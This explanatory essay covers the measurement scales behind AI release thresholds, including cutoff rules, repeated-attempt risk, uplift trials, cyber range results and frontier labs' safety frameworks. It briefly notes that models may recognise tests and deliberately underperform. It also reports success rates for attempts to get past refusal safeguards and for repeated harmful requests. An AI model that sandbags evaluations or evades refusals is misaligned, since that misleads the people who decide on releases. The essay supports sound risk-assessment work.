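Suppose a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and holding it back costs c however dangerous the model is. Releasing it is better if the expected harm, given the model's score, is below c. If expected harm always rises with the score, the developer needs only a cutoff score and can release the models below it and hold back the rest.

Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, worked out when cutoffs are enough. Scores have a monotone likelihood ratio if, for any two levels of danger, the probability of score x at the higher level divided by its probability at the lower level always rises with x. A higher score is then stronger evidence of danger, whatever the developer believed beforehand. Karlin and Rubin proved that in this case, under some conditions on the losses from wrong decisions,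 for every other rule some cutoff rule does at least as well at every level of danger. Under a stricter version of the likelihood ratio condition, Brown, Cohen and Strawderman, in *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications*, showed how to construct a unique monotone replacement for any rule that lacks the cutoff form.

Suppose evaluators give a model ten attempts at an attack. They think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and succeeds on 20% of attempts, and a 90% chance that it succeeds on 1%.

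| Successes in ten attempts | Likelihood ratio, dangerous to safe | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 2 | 73 | 89% |

Each further success multiplies the ratio by about 25, so the condition holds. If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding a model back, the developer should hold back any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, which means any model that succeeds at least once. If it does 100 times as much harm, the limit is 1%, so even a model that fails all ten attempts is too risky to release, and the developer needs a longer test.

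Applying such a gate requires only an ordinal score, but the cutoff has to be updated whenever the scores are renumbered. When Epoch AI renumbered its capability index, for example, a rule that kept its old cutoff would have held back almost every model. Choosing the cutoff requires more than a ranking, because someone has to compare the harm from releasing a model with the benefits lost by delaying it.

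In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a gate for cyberattacks that avoids this comparison. The model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. It needs stronger safeguards once it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They chose zero because any other cutoff, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute. They also say their gate would stand even if their estimates of harm changed.

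The gate is simple to apply but cruder than it looks. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of 0.25%. Ten failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do the task, since a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. Success on this test also rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens and shows no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails within 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

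Any cutoff rule can fail if models recognise tests and deliberately underperform. A low score might then be more alarming than a middling one, and the developer might need to stop models with very low scores as well as those with very high ones. No permitted rescaling of the score can fix this.

### Spacing checks during training

During training, a developer has to decide how much further to train a model before stopping to test it again. This requires knowing how dangerous the model is now and having an upper bound on how fast that danger can grow per unit of compute or time.

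Suppose a developer wants to stop before a model's success rate at some attack reaches 1%, and the latest test puts the rate below 0.1%. If the rate can at most triple with each doubling of training compute, it needs just over two doublings to grow tenfold, so the next check must come before compute grows 4.3-fold. If the rate can grow tenfold in a single doubling, the check must come before compute doubles. When training continues during the test, the compute added in that time counts toward these limits.

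A smooth trend through past results gives the typical growth rate, but the developer needs the fastest plausible one. Zhao and colleagues found that small models whose training runs differ only in random seed can improve gradually or suddenly. A bound based on one run per model size could therefore be far too low.

The bound also has to apply to the harm itself. A bound of "at most five points per doubling" on an ordinal benchmark does not limit the danger, because those five points might cover almost none of the increase in danger or nearly all of it. A limit on the growth factor is meaningful for success rates because they have a true zero.

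A developer without such a bound could look for an early sign. Suppose that in every past run, models needed at least twice as much compute to carry out the attack alone as with hints. If a model still fails with hints partway through training, it should not succeed alone until compute has doubled, so the next check can wait until then. This method requires only the order of the two abilities and a ratio scale for compute. But it assumes that the next run will resemble earlier ones, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without increasing pretraining compute.

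### How much protection to buy

Choosing between several levels of protection requires knowing the differences in expected harm. In the table, the safeguard options are the same for both models, but model B would do ten times as much harm as model A.

| Safeguards | Cost per year | Expected harm, model A | Expected harm, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$0 | \$40 million | \$400 million |
| Basic | \$5 million | \$10 million | \$100 million |
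| Strong | \$20 million | \$2 million | \$20 million |

For model A, basic safeguards have the lowest total, \$15 million. Upgrading from basic to strong safeguards would cost another \$15 million and prevent only \$8 million of harm. For model B, the same upgrade prevents \$80 million of harm, so it is worth the money. Strong safeguards leave the least harm in both cases, so ranking the options by remaining harm doesn't show that the upgrade is worth its cost only for model B.

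Measuring losses in dollars is enough if a loss ten times as large is ten times as bad. Few people think this is true of deaths, or of damage a country could not recover from. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build an interval scale for such outcomes from choices between gambles.

A harm scale can assign 0 to no incident and 100 to a national power failure. To place a week-long outage at a hospital on this scale, a decision-maker compares the certainty of that outage with a gamble that brings the power failure with probability p and otherwise no incident. If the decision-maker finds the two equally bad when p is 2%, the hospital outage scores 2.

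People's choices between gambles also show which gaps between outcomes they consider larger. Let A, B, C and D be four outcomes, ordered from worst to best. Someone who would rather toss a coin between B and C than between A and D considers the gap between A and B larger than the gap between C and D.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists if the decision-maker's preferences meet certain conditions. The decision-maker must be able to compare any two gambles, and must prefer A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. No outcome may be so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not reverse the preference between them. The numbers on the scale are fixed once its zero and unit are chosen, so it is an interval scale.

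Suppose one safeguard would cut the chance of the hospital outage from 10% to 5%, and another would cut the chance of the power failure from 0.3% to 0.1%. The first lowers expected harm by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, so the second is worth twice as much. That ratio stays the same if we change the scale's zero and unit. If we knew only that the power failure was worse, we could have labelled the hospital outage 50, and the first safeguard would have seemed far better.

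People often break these conditions. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described choices many people make that violate the mixing condition. Someone who would refuse any chance of human extinction, however small, whatever the benefit, violates the condition on very bad outcomes. For that person, no finite number can represent extinction on this scale.

### When an attacker can try again

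The link between a model's success rate and the harm it does depends partly on how often someone can use it. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose three successive models have success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% at breaking into a particular kind of network.

| Attempts | First model (0.1%) | Second model (1%) | Third model (10%) |
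|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For an attacker with ten attempts, the chance of success rises most with the third model. For an attacker with 100 attempts, it rises most with the second, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts already had a good chance with the first. When the success rate p is small, making ten times as many attempts has almost the same effect as multiplying p by ten. Whether the risk of harm rose abruptly therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker has as well as on the models.

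Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the damage it would prevent gives a cutoff for the model's success rate, above which the safeguard is worth buying. Suppose the first successful break-in does \$50 million of damage, further ones add nothing, and a safeguard that blocks the attack costs \$10 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of at least one success exceeds 20%. The cutoff for the success rate per attempt is therefore 20% with one attempt, 2.2% with ten, 0.22% with 100, and 0.022% with 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 0.22%, evaluators would need to see about 1,340 failures in a row.

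In other cases, such as fraud, every success does separate damage. Expected harm is then the number of attempts times p times the damage per success, and it doesn't level off. With 100 attempts and \$50 million per success, the expected damage from the three models is \$5 million, \$50 million and \$500 million. If only the first success counts, the figures are about \$5 million, \$32 million and \$50 million. The two assumptions lead to nearly the same cutoff here, 0.20% and 0.22%, but their estimates for the third model differ tenfold. Anterola and colleagues assume that every success does separate damage. For each type of attack, they multiply attempts, success probability and harm per success, then subtract the harm attackers would do without AI. They then add up the differences.

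The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that p stays fixed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this assumption excludes attackers who learn from their failures and adapt. Such attackers would succeed sooner than the table shows.

Unequal targets can have the opposite effect. Suppose the second model's 1% is an average, and the model succeeds on 10% of attempts against one network in ten but never against the others. Someone who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen network then has only a 10% chance of getting in, not 63%. Someone who picks a new network at random for each attempt still has a 63% chance of at least one success. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that putting the average success rate into the formula can overstate how often repeated attempts at the same tasks succeed.

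Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data. They examined repeated attempts by several language models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make leading models answer 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of these chances fell much more slowly, because a few very hard cases kept failing over many attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which eventually answered every harmful request, so there were no hard cases to slow the average.

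Evaluators can't make as many attempts as the public will, so they have to extrapolate. Kazdan and colleagues estimate how success rates vary across problems, spend more attempts on the hardest ones, and predict the results of many attempts from a few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probability of a harmful response to any single query grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested.

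*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the formula for repeated attempts to queries instead of attacks. If a share F of queries have a risk below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. Even if 99.99% of queries are below the limit, when 10,000 users send one query each, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 63%.

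### Forecasting with a smooth metric

Small tests can miss rare successes, as they did with GPT-3's arithmetic. A smoother measure, such as the number of steps completed, gives some evidence on every attempt. It should be used to forecast the quantity that the safety decision depends on.

The 32-step attack shows both the benefit and the limit of measuring the average number of steps completed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 three months later. Neither completed the attack in a combined 25 attempts. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of its ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of its ten. Tracking only completions would have given no warning before April, but the average number of steps had been rising for months.

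But the step counts of earlier models could not show what average number of steps would accompany the first completions. The two April models also had the same average but different completion rates, though with ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

Wei described how to test a smooth substitute. A developer uses smaller models to forecast the substitute's value for a larger model, converts that forecast into a success rate, and compares it with the larger model's actual success rate. Hu and colleagues' forecast of a programming score passed a similar test. The developer has to repeat the test whenever training methods change, because the conversion may change too. For example, a conversion from prediction loss fitted to models like GPT-4o would have badly underestimated o3.

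Low variance is a good reason to use a metric in a forecast, but not to base the final decision on it. If a score has almost no random error but could correspond to a success rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, repeating the test won't help an attacker's target choose a safeguard. A few direct tests near the cutoff would help more.

### Test scores and adult outcomes

Education researchers have already tried to give test scores a scale based on consequences. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2013) examined how the gap between Black and white children's average reading scores in the United States changes in the first years of school. They treated the scores as ordinal and tried other plausible scales that kept the order. Some of these scales turned a growing gap into a shrinking one in one large survey and greatly reduced the gap's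 growth in another.

A second paper by Bond and Lang, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), replaced each score with the average number of years of education that children with that score eventually completed. If children who score 11 complete 10.6 years on average and those who score 12 complete 10.8, the step from 11 to 12 is worth 0.2 years. The table gives the gaps in years of predicted education.

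| Test | Kindergarten, uncorrected | Third grade, uncorrected | Kindergarten, corrected | Seventh grade, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Reading words aloud | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The correction is for measurement error. When a score is partly luck, children with high scores tend to end up closer to the average than their scores suggest, so the new scale moves high and low scores closer together. This is right for predicting one child's education, but it makes the difference between large groups look too small. Early tests contain more error, so the gap seemed to grow as the tests improved. After the correction, Bond and Lang found no evidence that the gap grew, and a few measures of family background explained most of it.

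In AI, too, a noisy test calibrated to outcomes can give the right estimate for a decision about one model and still understate the average difference between two developers' models.

In *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010) put children's skills on a meaningful scale by linking them to adult outcomes, mainly years of education completed by age 19. Their method also works with yes-or-no outcomes, such as high school graduation, by converting a skill into a probability. For AI, the equivalent would be the probability that an attack succeeds. They point out that the scale for a skill generally depends on the outcome chosen, because jobs and other activities use skills in different ways.

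Bond and Lang replaced years of education with the average logarithm of earnings at each level of education. The test-score gap still showed little sign of growing, but it was larger than the usual return to a year of education would imply. Likewise, the intervals between benchmark scores could differ considerably depending on whether the scores are calibrated to damage from fraud or from attacks on power stations. Such differences are a reason to calibrate separately for each threat rather than a defect of the method.

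### Economic measures

Economic measures seem to measure consequences directly. Wages, profits, insurance premiums and unemployment all have real units, and people already know why they matter. It is much easier to say how worried to be about a doubling of unemployment than about a capability index of 300. What customers will pay for a better model also shows how much they value the improvement.

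These measures suit decisions about jobs, taxes and investment, but are less useful for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. Revenue depends on competition, subsidies and how quickly companies adapt, and a model that its developer keeps for internal research earns none. In 2025 and 2026, as the leading time horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Prices also leave out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, so a model that helps criminals could be very profitable for its developer.

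Even a total in dollars, which has a true zero, depends on what people include, so a larger total isn't necessarily worse. The FBI recorded \$16.6 billion in reported losses from cybercrime in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use a global estimate of about \$500 billion a year. The larger figure covers more countries and unreported crimes, but it also includes spending on defence. If companies spent an extra \$20 billion on security and prevented \$10 billion of losses, the measured harm would rise by \$10 billion even though the attackers had achieved less.

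### Objections to consequence scales

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate consequences well enough for the estimates to be useful. The \$500 billion figure has a 90% interval from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of their other inputs themselves, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

Estimates this uncertain can support some conclusions, but not fine distinctions. In the central estimate, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would need its exposure cut to about 1.5% of open public access to keep the added harm below \$1 billion a year. This implies about \$67 billion of added harm a year with public access. With the lowest baseline in the interval, the added harm is still about \$13 billion, so public access exceeds the limit in both cases. If restricting access to approved customers cut exposure to 5%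 of the public level, the added harm would be about \$3.3 billion in the central case and \$0.7 billion in the lowest, so whether restricted access meets the limit depends on the baseline. A developer can use the first result but should collect more evidence before relying on the second. Where even a rough estimate of harm is impossible, a gate based on an ordinal test is a reasonable fallback, though nobody can say whether it comes too early or too late.

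Consequences also depend on defences and on how a developer deploys the model, which makes them awkward for a regulator who wants a fixed number for each model. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises thresholds based only on capability because they often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape.

In the break-in example, suppose the developer closes an attacker's account after ten attempts instead of 100, and the attacker can't open another. The cutoff rises from 0.22% to 2.2%, so a model with a 1% success rate is now below the cutoff instead of above it, even though the model hasn't changed. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can no longer limit attempts. A developer can use the same capability score to decide whether to offer a model through accounts and whether to publish its weights, if it converts the score into harm separately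 for each decision. But a company could argue for a convenient number of attempts, so someone else should check that number.

Timing is a more serious problem. Bond and Lang had to wait until children were over 22 to learn how much education they had completed, but AI developers replace their models within months. By the time anyone had counted the incidents caused by one generation of models, the calibration might not fit the next. This method also can't calibrate a scale for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no incidents to count.

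Evaluators can instead measure intermediate consequences, such as complete attacks on realistic test networks or the hours a model saves someone attempting a dangerous task. These are closer to harm than benchmark scores, but experts must still judge how they translate into harm. Incident data can correct that judgement within a year or two for common crimes, but a consequence scale for the rarest and worst outcomes will remain mostly a projection of what could happen, so its estimates should have wide margins of error.

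Finally, a consequence scale involves value judgements, such as how many days of delay are worth avoiding one death, and critics can object to this. A cutoff on any other metric involves the same judgements without stating them. A developer who holds back models with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous treats a dangerous release as 20 times as bad as a delay. Stating the ratio lets other people dispute it. People with different values may still agree on a cutoff, since everyone who puts the ratio between 4 and 75 would make the same choice after one success in ten attempts.

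A stronger argument for a simple, convenient metric is that inspectors can check it and developers can't easily manipulate it. The expected-cost argument can take this into account by comparing whole rules instead of metrics alone. Suppose an honest estimate of harm would lead to the right decision 90% of the time, but an estimate prepared by a company eager to release its model would do so only 60% of the time. If a threshold on training compute led to the right decision 75% of the time and all mistakes were equally bad, the regulator should prefer the estimate when independent evaluators prepare it and the threshold when the company does.

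## The scales behind thresholds in safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe the levels of ability at which the companies will add safeguards or stop development. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain almost no test scores. They define most levels in words, so people have to judge which level a model has reached.

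### Levels described in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. An earlier version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, but OpenAI dropped them because they didn't affect its decisions.

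Within each area, these levels form an ordinal scale, which is enough for a rule that assigns an action to each level. The ordering does not hold across areas. A High rating in biology requires safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only better security, so two High ratings need not mean equal danger.

Ranking levels of capability isn't enough to decide where each level should begin. OpenAI's framework defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't specify how likely a model must make such harm to reach a given level. A model that adds a 1% yearly chance of \$200 billion in damage adds \$2 billion a year in expected harm, while one that adds a 0.01% chance adds \$20 million. Either could count as a "meaningful" increase in risk under the framework.

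Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a consequence scale. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if its help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. For biological and similar weapons, Google also has a lower level, where the harm could be significant but not severe. Expected harm is the right quantity to use, but Google gives no figures for how much harm each level requires, so two careful assessors could agree on the expected harm and still disagree about the level.

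Anthropic has moved away from numbered levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy matched levels of capability to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, such as significantly helping people with an undergraduate science degree to make biological weapons. It now recommends that developers whose models pass a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. No ranking of models can establish such a claim about a change in probability. The recommendation covers the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

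### From test results to a level

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a given capability level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results, can ask experts to investigate further, and recommends a level after weighing all the evidence. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The scores therefore serve as warnings, which only require a scale that ranks models in order.

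OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first Critical rating, which the company gave GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, and OpenAI also suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data. It built a second test from 20 newer flaws, then had experts test the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks.

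A demonstration like this is strong evidence regardless of how the scores are numbered, because the model did what the level describes. But the Critical level refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so OpenAI still had to infer from the systems it tested that Astra could do the same to others.

The second half of the decision is whether the safeguards are good enough, and a ranking of safeguards can't settle that. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring for this reason, so the decision depends on how much risk remains with all the safeguards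 in place.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Whether a safeguard is worth that much depends on how much harm it prevents, which the labels High and Critical don't measure.

Google uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It then judges the model's "proximity" to that level. If the model still seems distant and the risk acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. An ordinal score can't support a judgment of proximity because it gives only rank order, not the size of the gap. Outsiders would need to know how Google measured the gap to tell whether moving the threshold was justified or merely convenient.

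Anthropic's early policy called for a safety buffer to cover a sixfold scale-up between tests. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer. In February 2026 it added that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research had become harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

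*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes comparing a new model with one that developers have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant tests, it probably needs no stronger safeguards. This method only requires ranking the models, without measuring the gap between them, but it doesn't help with a model that is better than all its predecessors. It can also mislead if the new model has gained a skill the tests don't cover.

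### What an uplift ratio measures

Uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model than without it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reports a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold uplift would bring significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk within acceptable limits.

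The ratio is meaningful for points, since zero points is a true zero. It implies 2.5 times the danger only if danger is proportional to points. The table shows three ways the chance that a plan works could depend on its score. In each, a perfect plan has a 10% chance of working.

| How the chance of success depends on the score | Plan scoring 25% | Plan scoring 63% | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
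| Proportional to the score | 2.5% | 6.3% | 2.5 | 3.8 points |
| Proportional to the fourth power of the score | 0.04% | 1.6% | 40 | 1.5 points |
| The same for every plan scoring above 20% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

The second row would apply if a plan had four independent stages that all had to succeed and the score gave the chance of getting each one right. Its ratio is by far the largest, yet the model adds less to the plan's chance of success than in the first row. The number of additional successful attacks depends on the difference between the chances of success with and without the model. If 1,000 people followed such plans, the model would add 38 successes in the first case and 15 in the second.

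Even the ratio of points depends on the rubric. Suppose half the points are for easy steps and half for hard ones, and that the internet group gets 50% of the easy points and none of the hard ones, while the Claude group gets 90% and 36%. These scores would give the reported averages. If the hard steps counted twice as much as the easy ones, the averages would be 17% and 54%, and the ratio would be 3.2. If they counted half as much, the ratio would be 2.2, so the same plans could give a ratio above or below 2.8.

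The ratio also could not have exceeded 4 in this trial, because the internet group averaged 25% and the other group could score at most 100%. The trial therefore could not have shown a fivefold uplift. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. That precaution was reasonable and didn't depend on the ratio being exactly 2.5.

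A trial can measure success directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. On one individual task, 69% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Chance could explain both differences.

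Success rates need no rubric weights, and an analyst can use the difference between them directly to estimate expected harm. But with so few successes, the estimate of that difference is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and its result sets no limit on what later models can add. A rubric gives some information about every participant, so it can detect a change sooner.

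### Steps, complete attacks and their cost

Cyber evaluations can also be scored by partial credit or by complete success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues used for their gate. In AISI's first published test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but most of that difference came from the three attempts in which Mythos Preview completed the attack. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. A model that stopped at step 22 in every attempt would also average 22 steps, but it would never take over the network.

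Steps also differ in difficulty. Moving from one completed step to two may need only a simple command, while moving from 22 to 23 may need an attack that few people could devise. A complete compromise is closer to what a defender fears than a count of completed steps.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) measures capability by complete compromises. Both Astra models took over a hardened simulated company network in every run that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was \$168. Cost can still distinguish between models that succeed every time, and it lets an analyst relate capability to an attacker's budget. At \$168 each, \$10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. However, the cost can change when a company changes its prices, even if the model stays the same.

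A model that can compromise a simulated network may not be able to cause harm in a real one. In these tests, the models had no safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI notes that its ranges also lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same caution about GPT-5.5's earlier success. If real defenders stopped nine attacks in ten, an attacker who always succeeds in the simulation would succeed 10% of the time, at an average cost of \$1,680 per success. Nobody has measured what share of these models' attacks real defenders would stop, and that share could matter more than any remaining difference between the models.

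Labels such as "easy" and "hard" need checking as well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports success rates on real software and hardware for four tiers of difficulty.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard tier than on Medium, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy than on either. Small samples may explain this, but the results don't support treating the first three tiers as an ordinal scale of difficulty for AI. A rule that required new safeguards once a model "reaches Hard" would assume an order that these results don't show. The top tier was harder for both models than the others, since neither solved anything in it.

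### How Mythos Preview came out seven months ahead

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this claim with a version of its capability index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored well above a straight line drawn through scores since early 2025. Dividing that gap by the line's monthly rise gave a lead of about seven months (90% interval: 3 to 13). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line (1 to 5).

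Like any lead over a straight line, this one is meaningful only if the index is an interval scale. If the line rose one point a month, a seven-month lead would be seven points. A link function that shrank the top of the index by 30% relative to the rest would then cut the lead to about five months, although Mythos Preview would still be the stronger model.

Some people doubted that the model was stronger than GPT-5.5, partly because it had two versions. Many early comparisons used a preliminary version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. This probably explains why AISI first reported 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, while Anterola and colleagues count 6.

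Combining the results into one index also meant discarding some of the evidence closest to consequences. The stronger version completed a second AISI attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. Epoch AI had to leave this result out because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. An Anthropic benchmark measures how much money a model could steal from flawed financial programs in a simulation. Epoch AI instead used the share of programs the model broke into, so a program holding \$10 million counts the same as one holding \$100. That may be sensible for tracking ability, but it removes the information most useful for estimating losses.

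Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. These counts have a true zero, but they measure the whole search effort, for which Anthropic had provided up to \$100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

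Neither of the main decisions about the model needed the seven-month figure. The decision to restrict access depended on what the model could do. Organisations repairing their software needed to know how soon attackers would have an equally capable model. Measuring that lag between developers only requires ranking models by capability. AISI found in 2025 that models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in internal cyber tests, and later found narrower gaps. It warned that these gaps don't predict how soon such models will match Mythos Preview. Even so, a lag gives defenders a rough deadline, which a lead over a trend line does not.

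### Thresholds on the pace of AI research

All three companies also worry that AI will speed up AI research until safeguards can't keep pace. Their frameworks express this risk partly as a rate of progress.

| Company | Threshold for acceleration | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one year | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help |
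| OpenAI | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates |

Anthropic's version is the most precise. In its example, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which together have the effect of nine times as much compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly multiple applies twice and the effect is 9 × 9, or 81 times as much compute. Someone who took "double" to mean twice the usual multiple would expect only 18 times as much. The calculation also depends on compute having a ratio scale.

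The threshold concerns overall capability, and compute is only an illustration. Applying it to a capability index assumes that equal gaps in score mean equal progress. This assumption matters because some reported changes of pace are close to the threshold of 2. Epoch AI estimated the 2024 acceleration at 1.85, and Anthropic's index gave 1.9 or 4.3 for Mythos Preview, depending on where the trend line was broken. A different link function could move such a result across the threshold.

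Readers of an earlier version wondered whether it meant doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. The two can differ greatly, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments. The policy also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the speed-up, so a company has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. As AI does more of the research, evidence about that pace has to come from older and older models, whose places on the index are the least certain.

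OpenAI's threshold depends on how large a generation of improvement is. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example, and an improvement of that size would have to take about four weeks to meet the threshold. On Anthropic's index, the step was 6.5 points. That would take five months at Anthropic's trend before Mythos Preview, which was 15.5 points a year, so progress would have to be more than five times as fast. On OpenAI's own measure of prediction loss, the same step was a fall of only 0.002, which takes less than five days at OpenAI's pace since February 2026. Whether OpenAI has met this part of the threshold therefore depends on the scale. Loss is a poor measure of a step that came from reinforcement learning, but the framework doesn't specify which measure to use.

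The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly points out that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and has no measure for comparing one release with another. It proposes that OpenAI should halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This fixed cutoff avoids the need to compare generations. If the horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach the cutoff in about eleven months. But the horizon gives little direct evidence of how fast research is moving, and METR's estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks.

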